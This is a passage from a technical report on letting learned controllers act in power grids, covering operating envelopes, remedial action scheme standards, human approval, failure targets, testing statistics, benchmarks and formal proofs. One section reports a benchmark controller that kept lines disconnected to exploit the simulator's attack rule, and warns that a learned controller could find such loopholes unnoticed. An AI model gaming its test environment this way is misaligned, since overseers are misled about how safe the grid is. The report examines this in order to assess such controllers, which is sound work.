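| Many devices respond together | Limit the total load and generation that all copies can switch at once | Apply the same series of voltage dips to every copy, with customers' responses included |
| A failed check looks like a clean result | Act only on an analysis that is current, complete and shown to be working | Freeze the state estimate, disable the alarms and disarm a remedial action scheme without warning |
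| Restoration energises a line near people | Never close onto a section with a tag, a fallen-line report or a fire restriction | Attempt closure under each block, then again with the source of the block offline |

Testing the rows one at a time would miss the worst cases. In Wyoming, an analysis tool failed to detect the risk while a protective scheme was disarmed and wind generation was rising. The region might have withstood any one of these alone.

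## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

An operating envelope defines when a controller may act without approval and what it may then do. Engineers have to write it one action at a time, because a single permission such as "restore supply automatically" covers actions with very different risks. For example, closing a switch on a dead line can kill someone, while opening one is nearly harmless.

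### Four questions about each action

For each action, a utility needs to ask how much time there is to decide, whether the action can be undone, what happens if the controller takes it when it shouldn't, and what happens if the controller fails to take it when it should. The table gives answers for eight actions. These are judgements for a typical network, so the utility would have to check them against its own studies.

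Curtailed solar power is output that a plant holds back on instruction, usually because the network could not carry it. Splitting the transmission network means deliberately separating it into islands so that a disturbance in one cannot spread to the others.

| Action | Time to decide | Can it be undone? | If taken wrongly | If wrongly withheld | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a dead section | Seconds to minutes | Yes, after a check | Healthy customers stay off, and the real fault remains in a section due for restoration | Nobody on the feeder gets power back | Act alone |
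| Closing a tie | A few minutes | The switch can reopen, but an injury or fire is permanent | Overload, a fault that protection cannot detect, or a live fallen line | Customers on sound line wait for an operator | Act alone within set margins, unless a block applies |
| Reclosing a tripped line to test it | Under a second to about a minute | As for a tie | Repeated short circuits and voltage dips, sparks or injury | A brief fault becomes a long outage | Leave to preset relays; the controller may cancel attempts but not add them |
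| Releasing curtailed solar power | Minutes to hours | Yes, usually within seconds | Brief overload or high voltage | Lost energy and income | Act alone, in small steps |
| Shedding load | Under a second for falling frequency, minutes for an overheating line | Power can return, but the outage has happened | A needless outage, including for people who rely on medical equipment | Damaged equipment or a cascade | Leave fast shedding to relays; for slow overloads, shed agreed blocks if the operator has not acted in time |
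| Changing relay settings | Usually hours or days | Yes, but an error can stay hidden until the next fault | Protection fails to trip, or trips falsely | The grid has to stay in its present arrangement | Choose only among settings that engineers have approved |
| Splitting the transmission network | Under a second to several seconds | Slowly, because islands must match before they reconnect | A regional emergency on a healthy grid | Possible collapse of the whole network | Predetermined schemes only |
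| Restarting after a blackout | Hours | Partly; a failed step can collapse what is already restored | A second blackout, or a live line where crews are working | Each delay adds minutes to the blackout | Propose each step for a person to approve |

Whether an action can be undone depends on its consequences as well as on the equipment. A tie switch can reopen within seconds, but reopening it does not undo the injury to someone who was touching the line when it closed. A relay setting is also easy to restore, but a wrong one causes no symptoms until the next fault, which may be months away.

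The two kinds of error have to be weighed against each other. Let A be the harm from acting wrongly, W the harm from wrongly holding back, and p the probability that the action is wrong. Acting does less expected harm than holding back when pA is less than (1 − p)W, which gives

$$p < \frac{W}{A + W}$$

If energising a fallen line is a thousand times as bad as leaving one section without power for five more minutes, the controller should close the tie switch by itself only when the chance of that error is below about one in a thousand. The harm of waiting is counted as five minutes without power because the alternative to acting alone is to ask an operator, who will usually answer.

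The table leaves network splitting to predetermined schemes because nobody has a good estimate of p, the chance of error, for a learned controller in an emergency that a region may see once in decades. The formula alone seems to permit action even when p is high, because nobody can answer in time when the network is about to break up, and W may then be a regional blackout.

### The North American rules for remedial action schemes

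The systems already in service that are most similar to such a controller are remedial action schemes, which act over wide areas without human approval. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 of them in North America in about 2016, just over half in the west. The binding standard is NERC's PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which US regulators approved in 2017.

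Before a scheme enters service, its owner must submit the triggering conditions, actions, logic, settings and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. NERC chose the coordinator because it can see effects on neighbouring areas and is unlikely to have a business interest in the scheme.

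The standard also requires two tests of what happens when one component goes wrong. For a scheme that trips a generator when a particular line is lost, the first test assumes that the line is lost and one component of the scheme, such as a relay, fails. The grid must still perform as well as the scheme was meant to ensure. Owners can achieve this by duplicating parts, or by arming the scheme to trip more than necessary so that a partial response is enough.

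The second test is for inadvertent operation, in which a component malfunctions and the generator trips although the line is healthy. The grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. One defence is voting, for example requiring two of three devices to agree before the scheme acts. Defences against a failure to trip can conflict with defences against a mistaken trip, because adding a second device that can trip the generator by itself also adds another possible source of mistaken trips.

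After approval, a planning coordinator must re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, because changes in the grid can make a sound scheme ineffective or dangerous. The owner has 120 days to analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected, and must test the scheme's functions at least every six years.

A scheme faces fewer requirements if the reliability coordinator designates it as "limited impact". To qualify, it must not be able to cause or contribute to a cascade, instability, voltage collapse or similar widespread problem, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act. It is then exempt from the two single-component tests and needs a functional test only every 12 years. As a starting point, NERC accepted an existing western class of local schemes. A scheme belongs to that class only if its failure to operate would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less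 than 1,000 MW of generation.

PRC-012-2 protects the bulk transmission system, so FLISR on local feeders would normally fall outside it. The limited-impact class is still a useful model for FLISR, because an owner who can prove that the worst possible action stays local has ruled out the largest hazards. But the class does not cover danger to people, so a scheme that energised a fallen line and killed someone could still have limited impact in NERC's sense.

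### Australia's consequence ratings

Australia's market and system operator, AEMO, takes a more graded approach. Its *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) cover three ways a scheme can fail: not operating when needed, operating when not needed, and interacting badly with another scheme. Each failure is rated from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (immaterial) for damage to infrastructure, for loss of supply and for breach of operating rules. The worst of these nine ratings becomes the scheme's rating. The draft is not binding, and the final text may differ, since AEMO's *Publication of Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) records that the consultation has concluded.

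That rating determines how much engineering the scheme needs. Schemes rated 1 or 2 need duplicated equipment and communications that follow separate routes. Where practical, engineers should also test them by causing a real event on the network under controlled conditions. Lower-rated schemes need less duplication but still need functional and timing tests.

AEMO's worked examples show that failing to act can do more harm than acting without need. One scheme reduces the output of a 200 MW generator to prevent a line from overloading. AEMO rates the consequences of acting without need as immaterial and those of failing to act as moderate, because the line overloads. A second scheme trips up to 600 MW of generation and 600 MW of load to stop part of the grid from separating. AEMO rates the consequences of failing to act as catastrophic. None of its individual ratings for a false action is worse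 than moderate, although the summary column gives "major", apparently by mistake.

The scale is too coarse for a controller on local feeders. A scheme counts as minor for loss of supply if it cuts off more than 5% of demand in a state, and as immaterial if it restricts no supply. Blacking out a town falls between these two ratings. A distribution utility could keep the method but replace the percentages with numbers of customers and hours without power, and add a separate rating for injury.

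### What carries over to a learned controller

NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined system conditions" and takes corrective action. A learned controller may respond to combinations of measurements that nobody specified in advance, so it is unclear whether it would count as a remedial action scheme. The envelope can restore some predictability by fixing the trigger and the set of actions from which the controller chooses.

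Independent review is easy to apply to a neural network, though the reviewer needs different documents. The standard calls for the detection logic and settings. A neural network's equivalent is a file of numbers from which a reader can learn almost nothing, so the reviewer would need the training scenarios, the test results and the envelope.

Testing for inadvertent operation is harder with a learned controller than with a conventional scheme. According to NERC, the worst case for a conventional scheme is often all its programmed actions happening at once, so a few simulations may be enough. For a learned controller, the worst case could be any combination of actions it can choose. With 20 switches, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements.

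A cap on the number of switchings makes the test manageable. If the controller may change at most four of the 20 switches, the number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}+\binom{20}{4} = 6195$$

A computer can run that many feeder studies, each at a hundred load levels, in a reasonable time. The list also includes every intermediate arrangement, since stopping partway through a four-switch sequence is the same as changing only some of those switches. The controller must count changes from an arrangement that a person has approved. Otherwise it could make four changes, restart the count, and reach an arrangement that nobody has studied.

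The usual protections against component failure only partly work for AI. A second processor helps if the first one fails, but copies of the same trained network will give the same wrong answer to the same input, and having them vote will not correct it. The backup has to work differently from the network, as programmed FLISR does.

The rule on modifications is the hardest to apply to a learned controller. A change to a scheme's logic requires a new review unless it only corrects an existing error. Retraining can correct one error and alter thousands of other responses, so a learned controller should not get that exemption. If every retrained version needs its own review of up to four months, a utility might approve three versions a year. A controller that keeps learning in service could not comply.

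The standard is less strict about thresholds. Under it, lowering the power flow at which a scheme arms from 500 to 450 MW, with no other change, is not a functional modification. But in the Wyoming disturbance, operators raised a setpoint before a switching job, and the scheme then failed to act when needed. A controller that can change a threshold can disarm a protective scheme, so its envelope should forbid changes to its own limits or another scheme's triggers.

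After each operation, the owner of a conventional scheme must check whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether the response worked, and whether it had unwanted effects. A learned controller has no designed response to compare with, so a better test is whether it stayed within the envelope and whether programmed FLISR would have done better. The owner also needs a record of the controller's decisions not to act, because otherwise the analysis will miss actions that were wrongly withheld.

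Five years is too long between evaluations for a controller trained on particular grid conditions. AEMO expects yearly reviews, and additional ones when someone proposes new lines, generation or load that could affect a scheme. The additional reviews matter more here, because a new solar farm can create feeder conditions that the controller's training didn't cover.

### Whether a person must approve

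NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations says the human operator should have the final input. The cyber-security agencies of the United States, Australia and five other countries take a similar position in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance for all kinds of critical infrastructure. It recommends that operators and engineers take part in decisions, especially critical ones. They can supply context the system lacks and catch its errors, and taking part helps them keep the skills they will need in an emergency.

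CISA and its partners do not rule out automatic control by AI, but they advise caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and to plan how to bypass the AI if it fails.

The opposing argument is that some disturbances develop too fast for an operator to correct. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, points out that wind, solar and battery plants are replacing heavy spinning generators, whose momentum slows changes in frequency. Disturbances that used to develop over seconds can now take hundreds of milliseconds. Australia's draft guidelines require remedial action schemes to bring the grid within its limits without real-time operator intervention.

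As with Spain's hand-switched reactors, the argument supports automation in general but doesn't show that learned controllers are needed. *Assured autonomy* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same need for speed, arguing that faster grid control needs decision rules that are deterministic, certifiable and respect the grid's limits by construction. Software also has little time to check an action that must happen too quickly for a person to check.

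Shamseldein's own controller, for example, adjusts the output of 48 generators on a model of the north-eastern grid, a job that automatic generation control already does without human approval. In simulation, it reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99% compared with a tuned conventional controller. The same result on a real grid would greatly improve the quality of control, but the conventional controller is already fast enough to work without a person.

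The case for letting a learned controller act alone is strongest for decisions that must be made within about ten seconds to a few minutes, as in FLISR. Waiting for an operator matters on that timescale, but a computer still has time to simulate the plan first. The benefit may still be modest, since automatic FLISR at the five US utilities saved only slightly more customer minutes than FLISR with an operator's validation. When a decision can wait ten minutes or more, the delay from approval matters so little that a utility would need a strong reason to remove the approval step.

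One compromise is a veto period, in which the controller announces its plan and carries it out after, say, 60 seconds unless the operator stops it. This works when faults come one at a time, but in a storm 30 plans may arrive together, and an operator who doesn't object may not have read them. So the envelope should limit how many plans can await a veto at once and require active approval for the rest.

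People can also approve actions in advance, as they do for remedial action schemes. A conventional scheme has a known response, but anyone who approves an envelope accepts every response inside it, so they should judge the envelope by the worst action it permits. If that action would be intolerable, the envelope is too wide, however well the controller performs on average.

### Levels of autonomy borrowed from driving

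Some researchers describe grid autonomy with levels adapted from self-driving cars. According to *Cybersecurity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a person does all the driving at level 0 of the car scale. At level 3, the car drives but the person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no human intervention, and at level 5 it can handle any road and conditions that a human driver could. Shamseldein proposes an equivalent scale for grids and describes it as conceptual, with no role in certification.

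| Level | Grid equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0, manual | Operators set generators by hand and by telephone |
| 1, assisted | Automatic generation control |
| 2, partial | Software calculates generator settings and a person approves them |
| 3, conditional | AI controls the grid and people handle unusual cases |
| 4, high | AI acts within a stated domain, with checks and a conventional fallback |
| 5, full | AI acts under all conditions |

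The scale is a poor guide to how much authority a system has because its levels combine how sophisticated the software is with whether anyone checks its decisions. Automatic generation control is at level 1 although no person approves its signals, while level 2 requires approval. A protection relay has more freedom to act than either but is not on the scale. A buyer therefore learns little from "level 4" about which switches the controller may operate.

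*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which concerns computing systems in general, bases its levels on which actions a system may take. At level 3, a system may take actions of low or moderate criticality alone but must pass anything outside its domain to people, and there must be enough staff to handle these cases. It may take highly critical actions only at level 4, and only within a bounded domain. Basing levels on actions is closer to what a grid needs, because the same controller could isolate sections alone and still need approval for each step of a restart.

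The same scheme replaces a car's safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. On a grid, that return can be dangerous because reversing an isolation would reconnect the fault, and reversing load shedding could restart the overload it had relieved. Each action in the envelope needs its own fallback, chosen for the state the grid will be in when the fallback is used.

### Writing the limits

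The illustrative limits below show what an envelope can look like for the earlier example of a fault in the middle section of feeder A.

| Clause | Limit |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaker A has locked out, and its fault indicators agree on one location |
| Actions | Open the two switches around the fault, reclose breaker A once, close the tie once |
| Loading | Feeder B stays below 600 A, assuming the transferred section draws 20% more than before |
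| Number | Four switchings from the normal arrangement |
| Reversal | The tie may reopen at any time but may not close again without approval |
| Area | One fault at a time for each substation |
| Blocks | A tag, fallen-line report or fire restriction on the section; measurements older than ten seconds; another scheme or a person switching the same equipment |
| Fallback | Keep the fault isolated, leave the other switches as they are and call the operator |

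The loading clause allows for the extra power that customers may draw after an outage. With the 20% allowance, the last section's 200 A counts as 240 A. The transfer then takes feeder B from 350 A to 590 A, so the controller may proceed. If feeder B had started at 370 A, the total would be 610 A and an operator would decide, even though the sum without the allowance, 570 A, is within the rating.

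The system should treat every block as active whenever the block's source is offline. This will prevent some restorations, and the utility should count them. Otherwise, staff may see the block as a nuisance and find ways around it.

Rate limits also have to be tight enough to constrain the controller. Shamseldein's safety check restricts changes in generator output to 300 MW per tenth of a second, or 3,000 MW per second. No conventional power station can change its output nearly that fast, so the generators' own limits are tighter than the check. An assessor should find out how often a limit would have stopped the controller in testing, because a limit that would never have done so may be too loose to protect anything.

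The fleet-wide cap also needs a number. Under Australia's draft guidelines, remedial action schemes should not cut net generation by more than 100 MW after a single contingency, unless the operator and network company agree on another limit. In the earlier example of 500 controllers that each transfer 5 MW, that limit would let 20 act at once while the others waited. Moving load between feeders disturbs the grid less than losing generation, so studies might support a higher limit.

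The Australian draft also limits complexity. A scheme tied to one power plant or customer should normally respond to no more than four contingencies and monitor no more than four elements or variables. Wide-area schemes are exempt from the monitoring limit. Shamseldein's controller takes in about 700 values at each step, which may be part of why it performs well, but no reviewer can examine every combination of those values. A utility can keep the trigger and the blocks simple even when the controller is complex. Here they depend on a lockout, a few fault indicators and a short list of records, and an engineer can test each one.

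## Setting a failure target and testing against it

An operating envelope limits the harm from one wrong action, but it doesn't limit how often the controller makes mistakes inside it. A utility also has to decide how often it can tolerate each kind of failure, then gather evidence that the controller fails less often than that. For the most serious failures, ordinary operation will probably never provide enough evidence.

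### From consequences to a target

Suppose a utility's controller carries out 200 restoration sequences a year. One possible failure is a transfer that overloads and trips a healthy feeder. If the utility can accept this once in five years, the target is at most one such failure per 1,000 sequences.

Energising a fallen line calls for a stricter target. Let T be the highest tolerable number of deaths a year from this cause, D the number of sequences a year, and c the chance that one such error kills someone. The highest tolerable failure probability per sequence is

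$$p = \frac{T}{D\,c}$$

With T at one death in 10,000 years, D at 200 and c at 1 in 200, p is 1 in 10,000. c is the least certain of these numbers because there is little public data on injuries from automatic switching. If one error in 20 were fatal, the target would tighten to 1 in 100,000.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often.

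| Level | Needed once a year or less: chance of failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At 200 sequences a year, the hourly scale applies. One failure in 10,000 sequences is 0.02 failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1. If the utility had 500 feeders and counted each one separately, each would need the function less than once a year, so the per-demand scale would apply and the same 1 in 10,000 would count as SIL 3. A vendor's SIL figure therefore means little unless the vendor explains whether it counted sequences per feeder or across the whole utility.

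### What the standard says about learned components

Engineers can estimate how often a relay's parts wear out and add up the rates. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so for software the standard relies mostly on development techniques, which become stricter as the required level rises.

The current edition dates from 2010. Its software part rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices. That rating is weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use AI after justifying it to the safety assessor.

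A new edition of IEC 61508 is expected to be published in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition sorts AI into three "software technology classes". Broadly, existing safety standards can handle class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for class III. BSI's draft of the same title applies the standard as it stands to class I, and to class II only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it extends the SIL concept only to the hardware that runs the software.

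A deep neural network that chooses switching actions would be hard to place in class I, so most of its requirements would come from the companion specification, which was still being prepared in 2026. The comment period on the specification's third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives example applications, closed only in April. The draft of IEC 61508 also leaves each sector to choose the SIL, and there does not seem to be a published SIL for FLISR.

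A utility can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a conventional safety function around the learned controller. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier technical report, covers both this arrangement and the use of AI inside the safety function. On a feeder, the safety function would be a gate that blocks any command to close a switch onto a tagged or damaged line. The SIL would then apply to the gate, which engineers can build and review by established methods. The controller still needs its own failure target, because the gate can stop only the errors it can detect.

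### How much clean experience a target needs

If a controller fails with probability p in each sequence, and the sequences are independent, the chance of n sequences without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

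A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the utility needs more than half as much experience again.

| Target | Sequences needed with no failure | Years at 200 a year | Years if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 | 237 |

A first year without failures supports an upper bound of only 1.5% on the failure rate, or one failure in 67 sequences. This bound assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty sequences during one storm share the same weather, damaged sensors and network model, so they may provide much less evidence than 60 independent trials. The utility also has to notice every failure, including those that hurt no one, such as a fallen line that stayed live for ten minutes with nobody nearby.

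For a simple relay, it is fair to object that the calculation ignores everything engineers already know about the design. The objection is weaker for a learned controller because engineers have much less prior knowledge of it, although formal proof can supply some.

Pooling data from ten utilities would cut the 15 years to 18 months, but it works only if their grids and software are alike. Suppose nine utilities with underground cables never have a failure, while a tenth, with long overhead lines through forest, has one in every 100 sequences. If all ten contribute equally, the pooled rate is 1 in 1,000, which meets the target even though the tenth utility's rate is ten times too high. Differences in sensors, relay settings or the accuracy of network records could have the same effect.

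Updates cause a similar problem over time, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues ran a controller on 764 simulated weeks of a transmission grid, with and without each of its components. Adding the component that optimises generator output let the controller complete 43 weeks that it otherwise failed, but made it fail 19 that it otherwise completed. The change was a clear improvement overall, but anyone relying on the old version's record would have wrongly expected the new version to complete those 19 weeks.

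A utility that retrains its controller every year and restarts the count each time will never support a bound better than 1.5%. It can count earlier experience only if it shows that the update could not have changed the behaviour in question. That is sometimes possible after a small edit to written rules, but rarely after retraining.

Splitting the target between a controller and a gate reduces the number of trials needed. If the controller proposes a dangerous action in at most 1 sequence in 100, and the gate misses at most 1 dangerous proposal in 100, the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Each half needs only about 300 trials without a failure, and engineers can generate the dangerous proposals for the gate's trials artificially. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the controller and the gate fail independently, and a wrong switch record could mislead both.

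### Substitutes for years of operation

Simulation is the obvious way to get 30,000 trials, since a computer can run that many restoration sequences in days or less. The bound then applies to the simulated grid. Let ε be the share of real faults that involve something the simulator leaves out. Even if the simulator represents all other faults in the right proportions, n clean runs support only

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n} + \varepsilon$$

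because the controller might fail in every case that the simulator omits. With 30,000 clean runs and ε at 1%, the bound is still about 1 in 100, and more runs will hardly improve it. Effort spent on making the simulator more realistic would do more good at that point.

A controller can also succeed by exploiting the simulator's rules. The benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used disconnects lines to imitate attacks, but it cancels an attack if another attackable line in the same region is already out of service. They designed their controller to keep one such line disconnected in each region. It faced 62 attacks over the 764 weeks, compared with 2,378 when it did not disconnect those lines. They disclose this and note that a real attacker could choose another line and exploit the lost redundancy. A learned controller could find a similar loophole during training without its developers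 noticing.

Testers can learn more from each simulation by choosing which faults to simulate. Suppose that 1 real fault in 1,000 combines a failed fault indicator with a heavily loaded neighbouring feeder. A random set of 3,000 simulations would include about three such faults. If the team instead runs 3,000 simulations of that combination and sees no failure, the combination contributes at most about one failure per million faults. A search program can also adjust the fault location, load and sensor errors to find cases where the controller fails.

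Such a search is good at finding failures, but it shows little about how common they are, and finding none does not set an upper limit on the failure rate. It also explores only the conditions testers let it vary, so a search that kept data-centre load constant would have missed the Virginia load losses.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real devices to a simulated grid. A simulator calculates currents and voltages many thousands of times a second, amplifiers feed them to an actual relay, and the relay's trip signal goes back into the simulation. These tests expose communication delays, wrong settings and software that behaves differently once installed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had this last problem when part of their code kept using the grid's original layout after switching had changed it, on the competition's platform but not in their own runs.

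These tests run in real time. A sequence took 51 seconds in the Huntsville simulation, and at that rate 3,000 runs take about 43 hours and 30,000 take about 18 days, not counting the time to reset the equipment. The tests' main weakness is coverage, because a laboratory may have six relays in good condition while the utility has thousands, some of them old, corroded or wrongly wired.

Replaying past events tests a controller on recorded data instead of simulated data. For example, replaying the Wyoming disturbance could test whether the controller accepts a contingency analysis that wrongly reports no violations. The controller must receive only the data available at the time, including any errors, and must not have been trained on the event. Once it acts differently from the people who handled the event, the record no longer applies, and a simulator is needed to estimate what would have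 happened next.

Some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). A utility's archive may therefore contain no example of the events that require them. A trial on the live grid avoids the simulator's errors, but such events would occur no more often than in normal operation.

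### Learning to Run a Power Network

Most public test results come from benchmarks, which give every controller the same simulated problems. The best known is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019 and uses the open-source platform Grid2Op. The program under test controls a transmission grid in five-minute steps by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations, and in some editions by adjusting generators. A run ends early if the grid collapses. The task is to relieve overloads rather than restore feeders, so the results are only indirectly relevant to FLISR.

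*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists the leading methods of the 2019 to 2023 competitions. The 2019 winner combined reinforcement learning with imitation of worked examples. A tree search inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero won in 2022, and reinforcement learning supported by hand-written rules led in 2023. Programs with no reinforcement learning also took several top-three places.

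Zetto and colleagues tested their own AlphaZero-style controller on a small 14-bus grid. It kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, or 98.4% of four weeks. With no control actions, the grid ran for 10.5% of that time, and with one standard reinforcement-learning method it ran for 1.1%. The 98.4% figure averages the best points reached in four training runs, so it somewhat overstates the controller's performance.

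A controller with an average score of 98.4% could still have collapsed in about one run in 17. The standard deviation was 515 steps, and both figures would result if 94% of runs lasted the full four weeks and the other 6% collapsed nearly eight days early. Other patterns fit the same figures, and an assessor would need the individual results to know which one occurred. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so a 6% collapse rate would not be a forecast for a real grid.

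The most recent result comes from a 2026 challenge on a larger grid, with 118 buses. In the final test, the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues failed to complete 19 of 208 simulated weeks. It relies on conventional optimisation and short simulations. The team also tried learned components but detected no benefit. A network trained to choose actions directly performed worse after training than before, although the team cautions that this applies only to the models it tested.

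The same controller completed fewer weeks in the earlier validation round, 184 of 208, but scored higher, with 72.9 compared with 64.4 in the final. The score combines the cost of blackouts with operating costs and the use of renewable energy, so it can fall even when there are fewer collapses. Someone choosing a controller for safety should look at the failed weeks before the score.

Averages can hide slow decisions too. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports average reward, survival and decision time on Grid2Op. Krame Kadurha and colleagues give more useful timing figures, reporting that 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. A 10.2-second delay is acceptable when the next step is five minutes away, but it could be too slow for a controller that has to act within ten seconds.

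### Benchmarks for language-model agents

The June 2026 PowerAgentBench suites test whether language-model agents can carry out engineering studies. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the most severe double outages on a 39-bus network. An agent may simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before reporting the 20 it considers worst. GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the true worst 20, compared with 52% for a simple rule that starts with the most heavily loaded lines and 8% for random selection. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so a newer one may do better.

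The agent looks much stronger on another measure from the same test, but a high score on that measure is weak evidence of skill. The worst outage that GPT-5.5 simulated was, on average, 96% as severe as the true worst, while random selection reached 93%.

Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous outages missing from the part of an agent's report that simulation supports. This is closer to what an assessor needs, but their results tables do not include it. The test is also poorly suited to measuring it, because 52 outages are classed as dangerous and a report can list only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 62% of them. The simplified power-flow model leaves out voltage limits, so neither the Iberian nor the Wyoming collapse could occur in it.

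The companion suite, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), tests behaviour in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, agents had to repair a badly tuned model of a solar plant by changing four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten attempts, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another, agents had to pick out the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten attempts, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open-weight Qwen model never succeeded. When Haiku and Qwen failed, it was mainly because they had trouble operating the simulation software.

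The successful runs still contained errors in an unsafe direction. After one of the three dangerous faults, the lowest voltage was 65.5% of normal, but the five models' typical estimates ranged from 68% to 72%, which made the fault look milder than it was.

*PowerBench* (2026) finds that leading models do reasonably well on questions about one device but struggle with analysis across several devices, often after they have retrieved the evidence they need. Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that PowerAgentBench varies the grid's operating conditions but never corrupts the data the agent sees. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power grids, vehicles, computing and communication networks, and finds no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of them.

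Even with ten successes in ten attempts in these tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 26%, and it applies only to repeated attempts at the same task. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs on different grids and faults, all without a failure. GPT-5.5 typically took just under six minutes to complete the short-circuit task, so it could finish 3,000 runs in about 12 days, but building 3,000 realistic and sufficiently different cases would take much longer.

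## Proving limits on a learned controller's behaviour

Passing 3,000 tests can show that a controller probably fails in fewer than one in 1,000 sequences. A formal proof can rule out a particular failure for every input in a stated range, including inputs no tester thought to try. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the grid, and methods that are exact on small problems become slow or imprecise on large ones.

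Software can calculate provable limits on what a trained neural network produces, even though people cannot read a decision rule from its thousands of operations. This is possible because the network is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, with a simple function applied at each unit, or neuron. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

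### What a proof states

Let x be the controller's input, such as a set of voltages and loads, and π(x) its output. The simplest kind of proof shows that

$$\pi(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where D is the range of inputs covered and S is the set of acceptable outputs. It might show that the controller never asks a generator for more power than it can produce. A more useful kind concerns the grid's response, and replaces π(x) with F(x, π(x)), where F is a model that calculates the voltages and flows after the action.

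An assessor should examine D and F closely, because the result applies only within them. If D lets each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, the proof does not cover a load at 105% or a failed sensor that reads zero. In the earlier bound for simulated tests, 3/n + ε, a proof removes the 3/n term but leaves ε, the share of real faults that the model does not capture.

### A voltage controller with two neurons

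Suppose that a solar plant has pushed the voltage at its connection above normal by a fraction d, somewhere between 0 and 0.06. The plant's controller can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which makes q negative:

$$q = -\left(2\,\text{ReLU}(d-0.02) - \text{ReLU}(d-0.04)\right)$$

The new deviation is d + Xq, where X measures how strongly the voltage responds to reactive power. Let X be 0.5, and let the limit on the new deviation be 0.05.

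The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.04 and the second between 0 and 0.02, so q lies between −0.08 and 0.02. The new deviation is then at most 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.07. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. It includes the case where the first neuron is at zero while the second is at its maximum, which can't happen because both depend on the same d.

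Exact case-splitting avoids this error by treating each possible set of active neurons as a separate case. In each case the controller reduces to a straight-line formula, and here there are only three cases.

| Deviation d | Reactive power q | New deviation | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0 | d | 0.02 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | −2(d − 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | −d | 0.5d | 0.03 |

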